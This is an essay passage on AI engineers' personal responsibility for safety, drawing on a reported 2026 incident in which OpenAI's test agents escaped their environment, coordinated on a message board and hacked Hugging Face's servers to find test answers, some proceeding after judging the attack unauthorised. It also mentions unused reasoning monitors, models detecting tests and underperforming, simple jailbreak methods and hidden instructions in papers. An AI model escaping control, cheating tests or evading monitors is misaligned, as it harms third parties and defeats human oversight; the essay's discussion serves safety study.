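In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, got out of the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat by finding the test answers. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents shared information on an improvised message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

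Several people at OpenAI saw part of the problem before the company knew about the attack. The dates in the table come from Axios and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed | What they saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response didn't know about the board or grasp its significance |
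| 27 June | On-call staff | A security alert, which they traced to the message board | They decided that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | The security team | An outage caused by the agents' activity | They repaired the affected service, and testing resumed |
| 19 July | Security staff | Unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | They began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

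The agents broke into Hugging Face between the repair and the last alert. Could one careful engineer have prevented this?

The on-call staff on 27 June had the best opportunity, since they knew about the message board and could apparently have stopped the test. But they may not have known what the other team had seen a month earlier. Stopping one test might only have delayed the attack, since OpenAI restarted its tests after the July outage without understanding what the agents had been doing.

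Somebody could also have applied a known safety measure. OpenAI already used monitors on much of its other work to read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. An engineer who had insisted on using the monitors might well have prevented the attack, if someone had acted on the alert. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say who decided to leave them off, or whether anyone did.

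At least two employees had emailed warnings to OpenAI's top executives months before the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. As at Thiokol, people had reported a hazard to those in charge, who put the schedule first. In October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team who had been involved in investigating the incident, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings.

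So one engineer might have prevented the attack at several points, but different people usually had the information, the authority and the understanding. It is hard for outsiders to say more. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to investigate. They had six days to go through more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message-board entries. OpenAI also let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they couldn't examine what the internal team did in May, or why OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents with the attack.

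OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden that Boisjoly faced, because an engineer no longer has to prove that something is dangerous before stopping it. On 27 June, an on-call engineer would have had to defend stopping an important test, whereas under the new rule she would have to defend letting it continue. The rule is a good example of how an organisation can make an individual's duty realistic.

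Most of these failures are the ordinary kind that Kroll and colleagues describe, such as scattered knowledge and pressure to finish. But Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that AI itself is a source of disaster, and the incident is evidence against rejecting it. No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some agents reasoned that the attack was unauthorised and went ahead anyway. A company with an excellent safety culture would still need engineers who understood why models do this.

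### Whether sharing responsibility reduces it

The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* held AI developers highly responsible for most risks, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They answered over three rounds in late 2025, reading one another's reasons and revising their ratings. They thought users and the general public were the most vulnerable. This means that most of the people who could prevent the harm would not suffer it themselves, so they have less reason to prevent it.

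The study defines responsibility by three criteria: who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Mara can test her model for hidden instructions, and she probably should. But if the company is well run, her failure alone won't let the thief in, because somebody else will check. The company meets all three criteria more fully than she does, especially the last.

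The main reply to the organisational view is that responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them, so the organisation's responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce an individual engineer's. If two men push a parked car off a cliff, and neither could have moved it alone, each is to blame for destroying the whole car. Missouri's licensing board treated the Hyatt Regency engineers this way. Gillum had to answer for Duncan's failures as well as his own, but Duncan still lost his licence.

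The reply also applies to executives. The experts rated competition between developers among the most severe risks, with an average of 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous capabilities. An executive who rushes a launch can say that rivals would otherwise launch first, much as Mara can say that her manager would otherwise have replaced her. If pressure from above or outside fully excused people, it would excuse nearly everyone at the company, including its executives.

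But the car example is too simple, because both men knew what they were doing and either could have stopped. In the email case, the data team didn't know that the designer would remove the confirmation step. It would be unfair to blame them as much for the theft as a manager who knew about the flaw and launched anyway. The reply shows that having colleagues doesn't reduce Mara's responsibility, though having less knowledge or control than they do still can.

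*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) holds engineers responsible for the ethical questions they can influence, within the limits set by managers and earlier decisions. If a company asks a team to keep birds off a property, the engineers can choose between, say, netting and poison, and they should consider how each would affect the birds. If the company has already specified poison, they have much less to decide, although they can still object.

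Under this rule, the company would owe Mara time to read about new attacks, the authority to delay a launch when she finds a serious flaw, and a manager who has to answer her warnings. The more of these she has, the more the public can fairly expect of her. An engineer with none of them still has some responsibility, because some precautions need very little authority. The colleague who retrained the email model could have told Mara about the change without asking anyone's permission, and she could just as freely have noted in her results which version she had tested.

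A company that wants to avoid blame can easily abuse either side of this argument. It can say that every engineer is responsible for safety while giving none of them the power to stop anything, or that safety belongs to a special team, so that the other engineers stop thinking about it. Engineers can protect themselves from being given responsibility without power by asking, before they start, who can stop the launch and what evidence would persuade that person. If nobody would stop it for any reason, they have to decide whether to work on the product at all.

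## The view that engineers should refuse the work or leave

Suppose Mara moves to the team that trains the model that the email product runs on. The company hopes this work will lead to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and many of her colleagues think a superintelligence might kill everyone. Mara is competent and well read, applies every known safety measure and reports every flaw she finds. People who think engineers should refuse dangerous work would say she is still doing wrong, because nobody should be building superintelligence yet.

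### When careful work is not enough

Known measures can make an email model reasonably safe, so Mara can do her duty by applying them. But if no known measure would make a superintelligence safe, she could apply every one and barely reduce the danger. Her safety work might even bring the danger closer by helping the project succeed. Likewise, a carpenter who knew that Clifford's ship couldn't survive the crossing should have refused to prepare it for sea, however good his carpentry.

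AI companies accept a version of this principle too. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI told the New York City Council that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Dwyer said nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. An engineer who thinks her company has no such case could cite Dwyer's statement when she refuses the work.

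On a web forum, one commenter thought that working for an AI company was less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company. Another replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill 8 billion. A 10% chance of that is 800 million expected deaths, as many as tobacco would cause in a century at that rate. But tobacco workers know that their product kills, while an AI engineer may honestly doubt that hers will, so she could be less to blame even if the expected harm is greater.

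### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. He was leaving the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

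The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Coxon as saying that Anthropic understood the stakes but believed it had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press but admit their fears in private. His warning followed that summer's hacking incidents at both companies (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

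Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still had equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He objected to the whole project, unlike Boisjoly, who had warned about a particular seal on a particular night.

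Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg cautions that the size of the audience isn't evidence that Coxon is right, since repetition can lead people to believe a claim whether or not it is true. The public was also more willing to listen than in 2024, after a year of anger about data centres. About a week later, Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reported that two Google DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, had quit with similar warnings.

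Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Republican senator Ted Cruz said that he, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, were preparing a bill together. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes plans for a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and for a special committee on AI. But one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The House's Republican leaders showed no urgency, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election.

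It is hard to tell how much of this Coxon caused. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on legislation "for quite a while". Within days of the resignation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down. But in early October Izaguirre described Congress as inactive, and President Trump had signed an agreement that relied on voluntary steps by the companies.

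### Evan Hubinger's decision to stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, known as alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports.

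In his reply, Hubinger only hinted at why he stayed, saying he believed Anthropic was trying its best. That speaks well of his colleagues, but a company can try its best and still fail. Stanciuc infers that Hubinger accepts the reasoning Coxon rejected, that if one company stops, whoever worries least about the danger will lead. Hubinger may well think so, but he didn't say so in his reply. The writer Cal Newport found such replies more shocking than the resignation, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

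However, Coxon helped make models more capable, while Hubinger looks for ways to keep them safe. Even if they agreed completely about the danger, both could be right about what to do, depending on who would replace them.

### Whether someone else would do the job

According to the replaceability argument, Mara should compare what would happen if she stayed with what would happen if she left. If she leaves, the company will hire somebody else, perhaps somebody less careful, so she does no good by leaving.

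Suppose an engineer tests a model for dangerous behaviour. She misses one serious flaw in ten and her replacement would miss two, so her leaving would double the number of serious flaws that get through. Now suppose her job is to make the model more capable, and her replacement would be slower at it. If the project is too dangerous, that delay is a benefit. The prospect of a worse replacement is therefore a reason to stay in a safety job but to leave a job like Coxon's.

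One departure won't slow the company much, though. If Mara's team has 50 people and her job stays empty for three months, the team loses 2% of its work over that period, or about two days. If the company then hires her replacement from a rival, the rival loses time too. If Mara goes to a rival, the field hardly slows, which is one reason to leave the industry instead, as Coxon did.

An engineer can also be to blame for work that someone else would have done, just as a getaway driver is still to blame even if the robbers knew other drivers. But if Mara's users would be less safe without her, she needs a better reason to leave than not wanting to be involved in what happens to them.

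The argument is more worrying if engineers, companies and governments all accept it, because then they all keep racing, including those who would prefer that everyone stopped.

### Leaving together

In a 2025 forum debate, a researcher who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable said the job was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence, but counted the faster progress as a downside. The researcher would probably have quit if many people at other companies had felt the same way, but didn't think they would act on it.

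Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, so a hunter who doubts that the others will does better to catch a rabbit alone. Suppose that 200 people at a company can train its best models and that the company can replace ten of them every three months. If five leave, it can replace them all within three months. If 100 leave, it needs two and a half years, even though it could quickly replace any one of them.

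So before a researcher resigns, she needs to know what her colleagues would do. A pledge to resign only if 99 of them also resign would let her find out without the risk of leaving alone.

So far, AI workers have mostly acted together by signing petitions, which a company can ignore more easily than a collective refusal to work, because it needs those workers to train its models. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg. At Google, about 600 employees reportedly opposed a deal for classified AI work with the Pentagon. Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Alex Turner spent months urging stronger restrictions and resigned after the company signed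 the deal.

Resignations have more effect when researchers are hard to replace. If the company in the example could replace only two people a quarter, it would need two and a half years to recover from 20 departures. But researchers may not stay hard to replace. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) said that AIs already write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and guessed that there was about a 50% chance of the companies automating AI research by the end of 2028. A company whose AIs do the research won't need to replace the researchers who leave. Researchers who expect to refuse at some point therefore have a reason to do it soon, even though the evidence of danger may be stronger later.

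### Speaking out from inside

Engineers who stay can still speak out. The same 2025 debate began when two writers urged AI company employees who would prefer an international ban on superintelligence to say so publicly, even if they kept their jobs. They wanted others to praise employees who did and to distrust the motives of those who joined AI companies and said nothing.

They argued that silence misleads politicians, who reasonably assume safety researchers would object if the race were reckless. A supporter added that when officials hear that experts fear extinction, some ask whether the experts actually want to stop. The writers also thought calling for a rule that binds every company was less disloyal than asking one's own employer to slow down alone. They warned that people who keep quiet to protect their influence may gradually stop wanting to use it.

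A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed, arguing that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy the people inside the company whom safety staff most need to persuade. Senior managers might see safety staff as troublemakers and listen to them less on important technical decisions. An internal memo could reach the same colleagues with fewer drawbacks. The researcher also thought a ban had little chance politically, and that people who don't call for one may simply disagree with it. Another participant, who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause, now thought it premature and didn't want to use up political support before there was better evidence of danger.

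A former OpenAI employee had once favoured quiet influence but no longer did. They had been afraid to speak publicly even when leaving the company would hardly have mattered, and in hindsight often couldn't identify anything worth fearing.

The DeepMind researcher had doubted that a handful of safety staff could add much to warnings from scientists as famous as Geoffrey Hinton. The events of September 2026 are evidence against that. paddo argues that Coxon's posts spread so far because current employees of the companies confirmed them. But public opinion had changed by then, so the same statements might have achieved little a year earlier. Employees elsewhere may also be less safe than Hubinger was, whatever legal protection they have, and OpenAI's disputed firings of safety staff came a month later.

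### Whether safety work does more harm than good

Some critics think safety researchers contribute to the AI race just by working at AI companies. One forum writer complained that a careers charity was recommending jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, including some in IT support and product engineering, to people who wanted to reduce the risks of AI. The writer argued that companies use their safety teams to look responsible, which helps them resist stricter rules and recruit idealistic engineers, and that the teams can't keep up with the growth of the models. The charity removed one of the listings and kept most of the others.

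Defenders replied that engineers are more likely to take the risks seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who is worried. Safety staff can also see what the company is doing, object in writing and, if necessary, disclose recklessness. The critic asked when they would do so, if not now. That is a fair question for anyone who stays in order to be there at a critical moment, and it is easier to answer honestly beforehand.

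The DeepMind researcher doubted that a mass resignation would stop the companies from appearing to work on safety. Much of the ordinary work of getting a model to follow instructions looks like safety research to a politician, and most of the people who do it wouldn't quit.

The case for refusing the work or leaving depends a good deal on the job. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains that he left a charitable funder, where he had studied the risks of AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. That work could plausibly make the model safer, which is much harder to say of running the company's office network.

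### Warning without a plan

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. Coxon named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and published no emails showing that executives had ignored a danger. The journalist Taylor Lorenz thought such vague fear would lead to "terrible policy". Another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed no secrets about how they worked.

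This criticism is partly unfair. As paddo points out, Coxon had suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He later testified to the New York City Council, which was considering whether to require outside approval of AI systems. He also couldn't publish proof of misconduct that he said he hadn't seen. Forlini concedes that Coxon's lack of detail may make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they won't feel they have to prove everything first.

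But the next engineer to resign could learn from the criticism. LeMessurier could tell Citicorp which joints to weld. Turner objected that the Pentagon deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, so Google knew what it would have to change to satisfy him. If Mara resigned, she could say what would bring her back, such as a test that the company must pass before it trains a larger model. She would first have to find a test that other competent people accepted.

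## Whether there are safety standards definite enough to follow

An engineer can hold her company to a test, or test her own product properly, only if competent people broadly agree on what a good test is. Most of the views above depend on such agreement. A licensing board has to know what to examine, a jury has to hear what careful engineers do, and a company can't schedule a test that nobody has designed. If nobody knows how to make AI safe, Mara can't follow an instruction to apply known measures. If a great deal is known but it changes faster than anyone can keep up with, she will fail in her duty however hard she works. The case for refusing the work is the only one that gets stronger as less is known.

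### What the main documents require

The best-known American document is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023. It is voluntary, and NIST is now revising it. It is written for organisations, and the parts most relevant to Mara are two items on accountability. NIST expects an organisation to write down who does what about AI risk, make this clear to individuals and teams, and train its staff. So Mara's employer should tell her what her job is and prepare her for it, but the framework does not specify what she should do to an email model.

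ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, works in much the same way. In a comparison of the two documents, NIST matches its item on roles to the ISO clauses on responsibilities, competence, awareness and communication. Under the competence clause, the company decides which skills the work needs and makes sure people have them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to law, because companies use it to comply with the EU AI Act. For the most advanced models, it covers evaluation, risk assessment, information security and the reporting of serious incidents, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. Signing is optional, and Meta had not signed by December 2025, though more than two dozen companies had, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Under the code, companies assign responsibility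 for risks among their staff, so an engineer's duties under it are the ones her company assigns her.

Some companies' safety frameworks are closer to instructions. Nvidia's rates the risk of each model from one to five. At the lowest two levels, engineering teams document their test results. At level three they also document their precautions, and the company reviews these periodically. A level-four model needs a detailed risk assessment and a business unit leader's approval, and a level-five model needs approval from an independent committee. An Nvidia engineer can therefore tell what to document and whose approval to get. Most frameworks, however, concentrate on what the company will do if a model becomes dangerous. Under its framework, for example, OpenAI would halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until specified safeguards were in place. Bengio and colleagues found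 that the frameworks differ on thresholds and on how often to test, and that, unlike standards in aviation and nuclear power, they rarely put a number on acceptable risk.

The *International AI Safety Report* sets no requirements. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it summarises evidence without recommending policies. It may still be the most useful of the five documents for Mara, because it describes particular failures. Researchers have got past models' safety training in three ways, all of which Mara could try in an afternoon: putting a harmful request in the past tense, splitting it into smaller steps, and writing it in a language that was rare in the training data.

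But the report covers only evidence published before December 2025. It concluded that AI systems could not yet escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. Five months after it came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped them, so the conclusion may have been right, but an engineer still relying on the report in July would have had a poor idea of what agents could do. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on AI in engineered systems over three months and found new risks emerging almost daily, much faster than standards were changing.

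None of the five documents gives Mara a list of attacks to try on an email model, or an attack success rate at which she should stop the launch. More specific guidance may be coming, since NIST has been adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems. For now, an engineer who follows every standard has mostly done what her employer told her to, and the standards leave the employer a lot of choice.

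### Practices that are already settled

Competent people agree on more than the standards contain. They agree that engineers should keep test data out of the training data, limit who can use or alter a model, test it before release, and report what goes wrong after release. Mara could apply all of these to the email model by testing it on emails it has never seen, letting only a few colleagues change it, hiring someone to attack it, and logging every payment a customer disputes.

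People agree much less about how much of this is enough. The result of an attack exercise depends on the attackers, their instructions and the number of rounds. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no flaws doesn't mean the risk is low, and that there is little evidence of how well any of these practices work in the real world, partly because companies report few incidents. Mara plainly fails in her duty if she doesn't test at all, but if she tests for a week and finds nothing, she can't be sure whether a second week would be worthwhile.

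She also has to keep current after launch as part of maintaining the product, since an email model that passed every known test in March may fail one published in May. A mathematical proof that NIST (2026) announced in June, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, supports monitoring AI systems continuously and updating their security.

### The COVID-19 tools

The hurried COVID-19 tools that Sharma describes show what happens when engineers ignore settled practice. By the third update of their review in the *BMJ*, Laure Wynants and colleagues had examined 232 models, many of them ordinary statistical formulas, that predicted who had COVID-19 or how ill a patient would become. They recommended none for use with patients and thought two promising enough to test further.

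In a 2021 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Michael Roberts and colleagues looked only at machine learning applied to chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 415 relevant papers from between January and early October 2020 and discarded those that fell short on basic quality, often because they left out essential details of the method. They examined the remaining 62 closely and found that none described a model fit for clinical use.

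Developers kept making the same basic errors. Many took their images from public collections that had borrowed from one another, so the same scan could appear in both the training and test data. This error, called data leakage, makes a model look better than it is. Some developers compared adults who had COVID-19 with children aged one to five who had other kinds of pneumonia, so their models could score well just by telling adults from children. Wynants's team found developers who chose comparison patients unlike the people a doctor would see, left out patients whose outcome wasn't yet known, or fitted models so closely to their data that the models would probably do worse on new patients.

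Avoiding these problems required no new research. Both teams judged the models with PROBAST, a checklist available since 2019. Introductory courses teach students to keep test data separate, and a computer can find duplicate images quickly. The developers had good reason to hurry, but releasing a model sooner saves nobody if it doesn't work. A duty to apply known measures would therefore have given developers plenty of specific things to do in 2020, and most of these tools would have failed to meet it.

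The checks would have shown only whether a model read scans accurately. They are much less useful for a model that can detect when it is being tested.

### Questions on which experts disagree

One of the hardest open questions is whether anyone can verify a model's aims. Suppose Mara wants to know whether the email model is trying to help the customer or has only learned to behave well when somebody is checking. She can test it, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. She could try to look inside the model, but the techniques for doing so rely on large simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly. Their report concludes that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

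The field had not solved the problem of writing definite safety standards by the summer of 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, still lists verification and loss-of-control risk assessment as research topics. That month, nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities and governments met in Seoul. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), speakers described detectors that a model learns to evade and evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power of real deployment. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants at a similar meeting in March were still working on how to write safety standards that an auditor could check.

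Experts also disagree about which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 AI-written research proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which rose to 68% only for judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident afterward.

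Baig and colleagues also report that experts agreed 77% of the time on clearer cases. These were 92 pairs of proposals that the team selected because one researcher was confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.

A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. They had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, which does come to ten minutes each. They might have agreed more often if they had spent a day on each proposal.

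The reasons the researchers disagreed are more relevant to a duty to keep current. In 9% of cases, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work, and reading more would have helped. In 17%, somebody had misread the proposal. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and 21% came from different views of what makes research valuable. Keeping up with the literature might not resolve those disagreements.

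Safety researchers may still agree on some things. Ten cancer specialists might disagree just as much about which new trial to fund, yet all wash their hands before surgery. The study is evidence about the frontier of the field, where Mara's colleagues who train the largest models do much of their work. It has little bearing on whether she should test her email model for hidden instructions. A board could reasonably discipline an engineer for skipping that test, but not for backing the wrong theory of how to verify a model's aims. On questions like that, it could at most ask her to tell her managers that the matter is unsettled.

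### How much there is to read

Even when knowledge is settled, Mara can't use it if she can't find it among everything else published. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 1,282 AI safety papers in 2025 at the conferences it studied, or about 25 a week, up from 580 in 2024 and 34 in 2020.

The time Mara needs for each paper depends on how closely she reads it. Coldicutt and colleagues spent 20 days on a literature search that covered 333 sources. If those were eight-hour days of one person's time, each source took about 29 minutes, although some were news stories and social media posts. Half an hour seems a fair estimate for a quick read of a technical paper. Three minutes for a title and abstract and two hours for a careful read are rougher guesses. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that one paper in twenty is relevant to Mara's job.

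| How closely she reads | Time per paper | All safety papers, per week | One paper in twenty, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 3 minutes | 1.2 hours | 4 minutes |
| Quick read | 30 minutes | 12 hours | 37 minutes |
| Careful read | 2 hours | 49 hours | 2.5 hours |

Reading everything carefully would take more than 40 hours a week, and even reading it quickly would take almost a third of a 40-hour week. It would be unfair to require engineers to do either. The amount of reading is also growing. If the number of papers grew as fast in 2026 as it had the year before, the quick read would now take about 27 hours a week.

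The count also leaves out a lot of work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety and that the newest work often appears first in preprints and blogs. But using a narrower definition of safety, which excluded work on particular applications such as electrical grids, they found only 1,780 papers in total up to July 2025. How much there is to read depends largely on what counts as safety.

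AI is also adding to the number of papers. Submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server, grew by about 9% a year for three decades, but Contaldi (2026) finds a recent jump that coincides with the spread of AI agents. In mathematics, single-author papers rose by 70% within a year. One survey paper can replace dozens of others, but *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) found that there are now too many surveys to keep up with. More than five surveys appeared in about a month on a single method of connecting models to other software.

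### Reading only what bears on the job

The duty is easiest to narrow by role, as in the table's last column. Mara needs to follow attacks on models that read messages from strangers and can act on them. She doesn't need to follow research on biological weapons, though a colleague who tests the underlying model for dangerous knowledge does. Quickly reading the papers relevant to her work would take her 37 minutes a week.

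She has to know what is relevant to her job before she has read it, which is difficult. Suppose her manager asks her to make the email model sound friendlier. This looks like a matter of style, so she might not think of it as safety work. But Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so she wouldn't have found the problem with her usual tests.

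Academic labels can also hide a hazard. The bias in the American model that underestimated how ill Black patients were would usually count as AI ethics, not AI safety. *Whose Safety?* found only 30 papers focused on race among 3,307 safety and ethics papers at the four machine-learning conferences that publish most of the safety research. Someone who built hospital software and followed only those conferences would rarely see a paper on race. Mara can partly protect herself by skimming every safety abstract and reading only the relevant papers. This would take her just under two hours a week. An engineer whose product makes decisions about people would also need to skim the ethics papers, of which there were another 1,213 in 2025.

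### Bulletins

Aviation has a better way of informing people about hazards. When the US Federal Aviation Administration finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist in others of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. The directive specifies which aircraft are affected and what their owners must do by when, and nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft without complying. An airline mechanic can therefore learn from a directive that a bracket is prone to cracking, without having to follow research in metallurgy.

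A similar directive for AI might cover every product in which a model reads messages from strangers and can move money, and give companies 30 days to add a confirmation step. Mara would have to read only one page, and her manager couldn't reject the step because it made the demonstration look clumsy. The method might suit AI well in one respect, because a few large models underlie many products, so one directive about a flaw in one of those models could protect customers of thousands of companies.

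But someone would have to issue the directives, and they would first need to hear about the hazards. Airlines and manufacturers have to report many kinds of failure, while AI companies report few incidents. Aircraft of one design also stay much the same for decades, whereas a company may change the model inside a product every few months. Even when a directive is issued, it may not prevent accidents if the issuer doesn't understand the hazard well enough. In November 2018, after the first crash of a 737 MAX, the aviation authority gave airlines three days to add new instructions to their flight manuals, but another MAX crashed the following March.

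AI safety bulletins already exist, but nobody is required to act on them. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), an August issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter with a 12-minute audio version, explained how OpenAI's agents had cooperated before the Hugging Face attack. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organises a year of research by agenda and includes a spreadsheet of the papers. Both would save Mara hours, but neither includes instructions for changing an email model. Without waiting for a regulator, her company could issue its own short notices and require teams to answer each one before the next launch.

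### One reader for the team

Somebody at the company would have to write those notices. Suppose Mara works in a team of eight. If all eight read every safety paper quickly, they would spend about 99 hours a week in total. If one of them, Priya, read the papers and briefed the team for half an hour, the total would be about 16 hours, including everyone's time at the briefing. Priya would also get better at it, because someone who reads 25 papers a week learns to recognise an old result under a new name.

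If Priya overlooks one important hazard in ten, so does the whole team. A second reader would catch some of the hazards she missed, but very few if both relied on the same newsletter.

Mara can delegate the reading to Priya, but part of the duty remains hers. She has to tell Priya when the product changes, because Priya won't look for attacks on payment systems unless she knows that the email model now makes payments. Mara also has to attend the briefings, act on them, and ask questions when her own tests show something that Priya hasn't mentioned. If Mara does all this and Priya misses a paper, Mara has the same excuse as the doctor whose nurse accidentally threw away the journal supplement. She doesn't have that excuse if Priya left in March, nobody replaced her, and Mara noticed but said nothing.

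If Priya reads for the team unofficially, in her evenings, the company has shifted everyone's duty onto her. To protect her, it would have to give her time for the reading and put the job in writing, which is roughly what the NIST item on roles already recommends. Someone working alone on open-source software has no colleague to do this reading and would depend much more on public bulletins.

### Letting AI do the reading

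An AI model could read all 25 papers in minutes and give Mara a list of the ones about email. Current tools seem reasonably good at this part of the job. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that AI agents matched a community of human researchers more closely in what they chose to read than in what they proposed to study.

AI models are less reliable at judging what matters. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the proposal that experts preferred 60% of the time on the 92 clearer pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Most of the other models did no better than chance. AI companies still seem to leave the larger decisions to people. *rTaste* (2026) cites an assessment by METR that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set its research agenda.

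A summary can also omit a crucial point or add a claim that the paper doesn't make. If Mara reads in a summary that a defence stops hidden instructions, she should check in the paper which attacks the researchers tried before she relies on the defence. The summarising tool is itself a model that reads text written by strangers, so someone could hide an instruction in a paper to call the defence excellent.

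Even so, these tools make it harder for Mara to claim that nobody could keep up. Every Monday she can ask one of them for new attacks on models that read email, and spend the time she saves on the two or three papers that look serious. An engineer in 2020 might have had to search for days to learn that a popular collection of X-rays came from small children. Today she could find out by asking one of these tools, if she or someone on her team thought to ask.

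## Whether codes, training and licences change what engineers do

Mara can look up a published hazard in minutes, but she needs a reason to. A personal duty might prompt her by teaching her about hazards she hadn't heard of, or by making her fear being sued or losing a licence. It might change how she sees her job, so that launching an untested model feels as wrong to her as operating with dirty hands does to a surgeon. It might also give her grounds to refuse when her manager tells her to skip a test. Researchers have studied knowledge much more than fear of sanctions or professional identity, and have hardly studied refusal.

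### The ACM experiment

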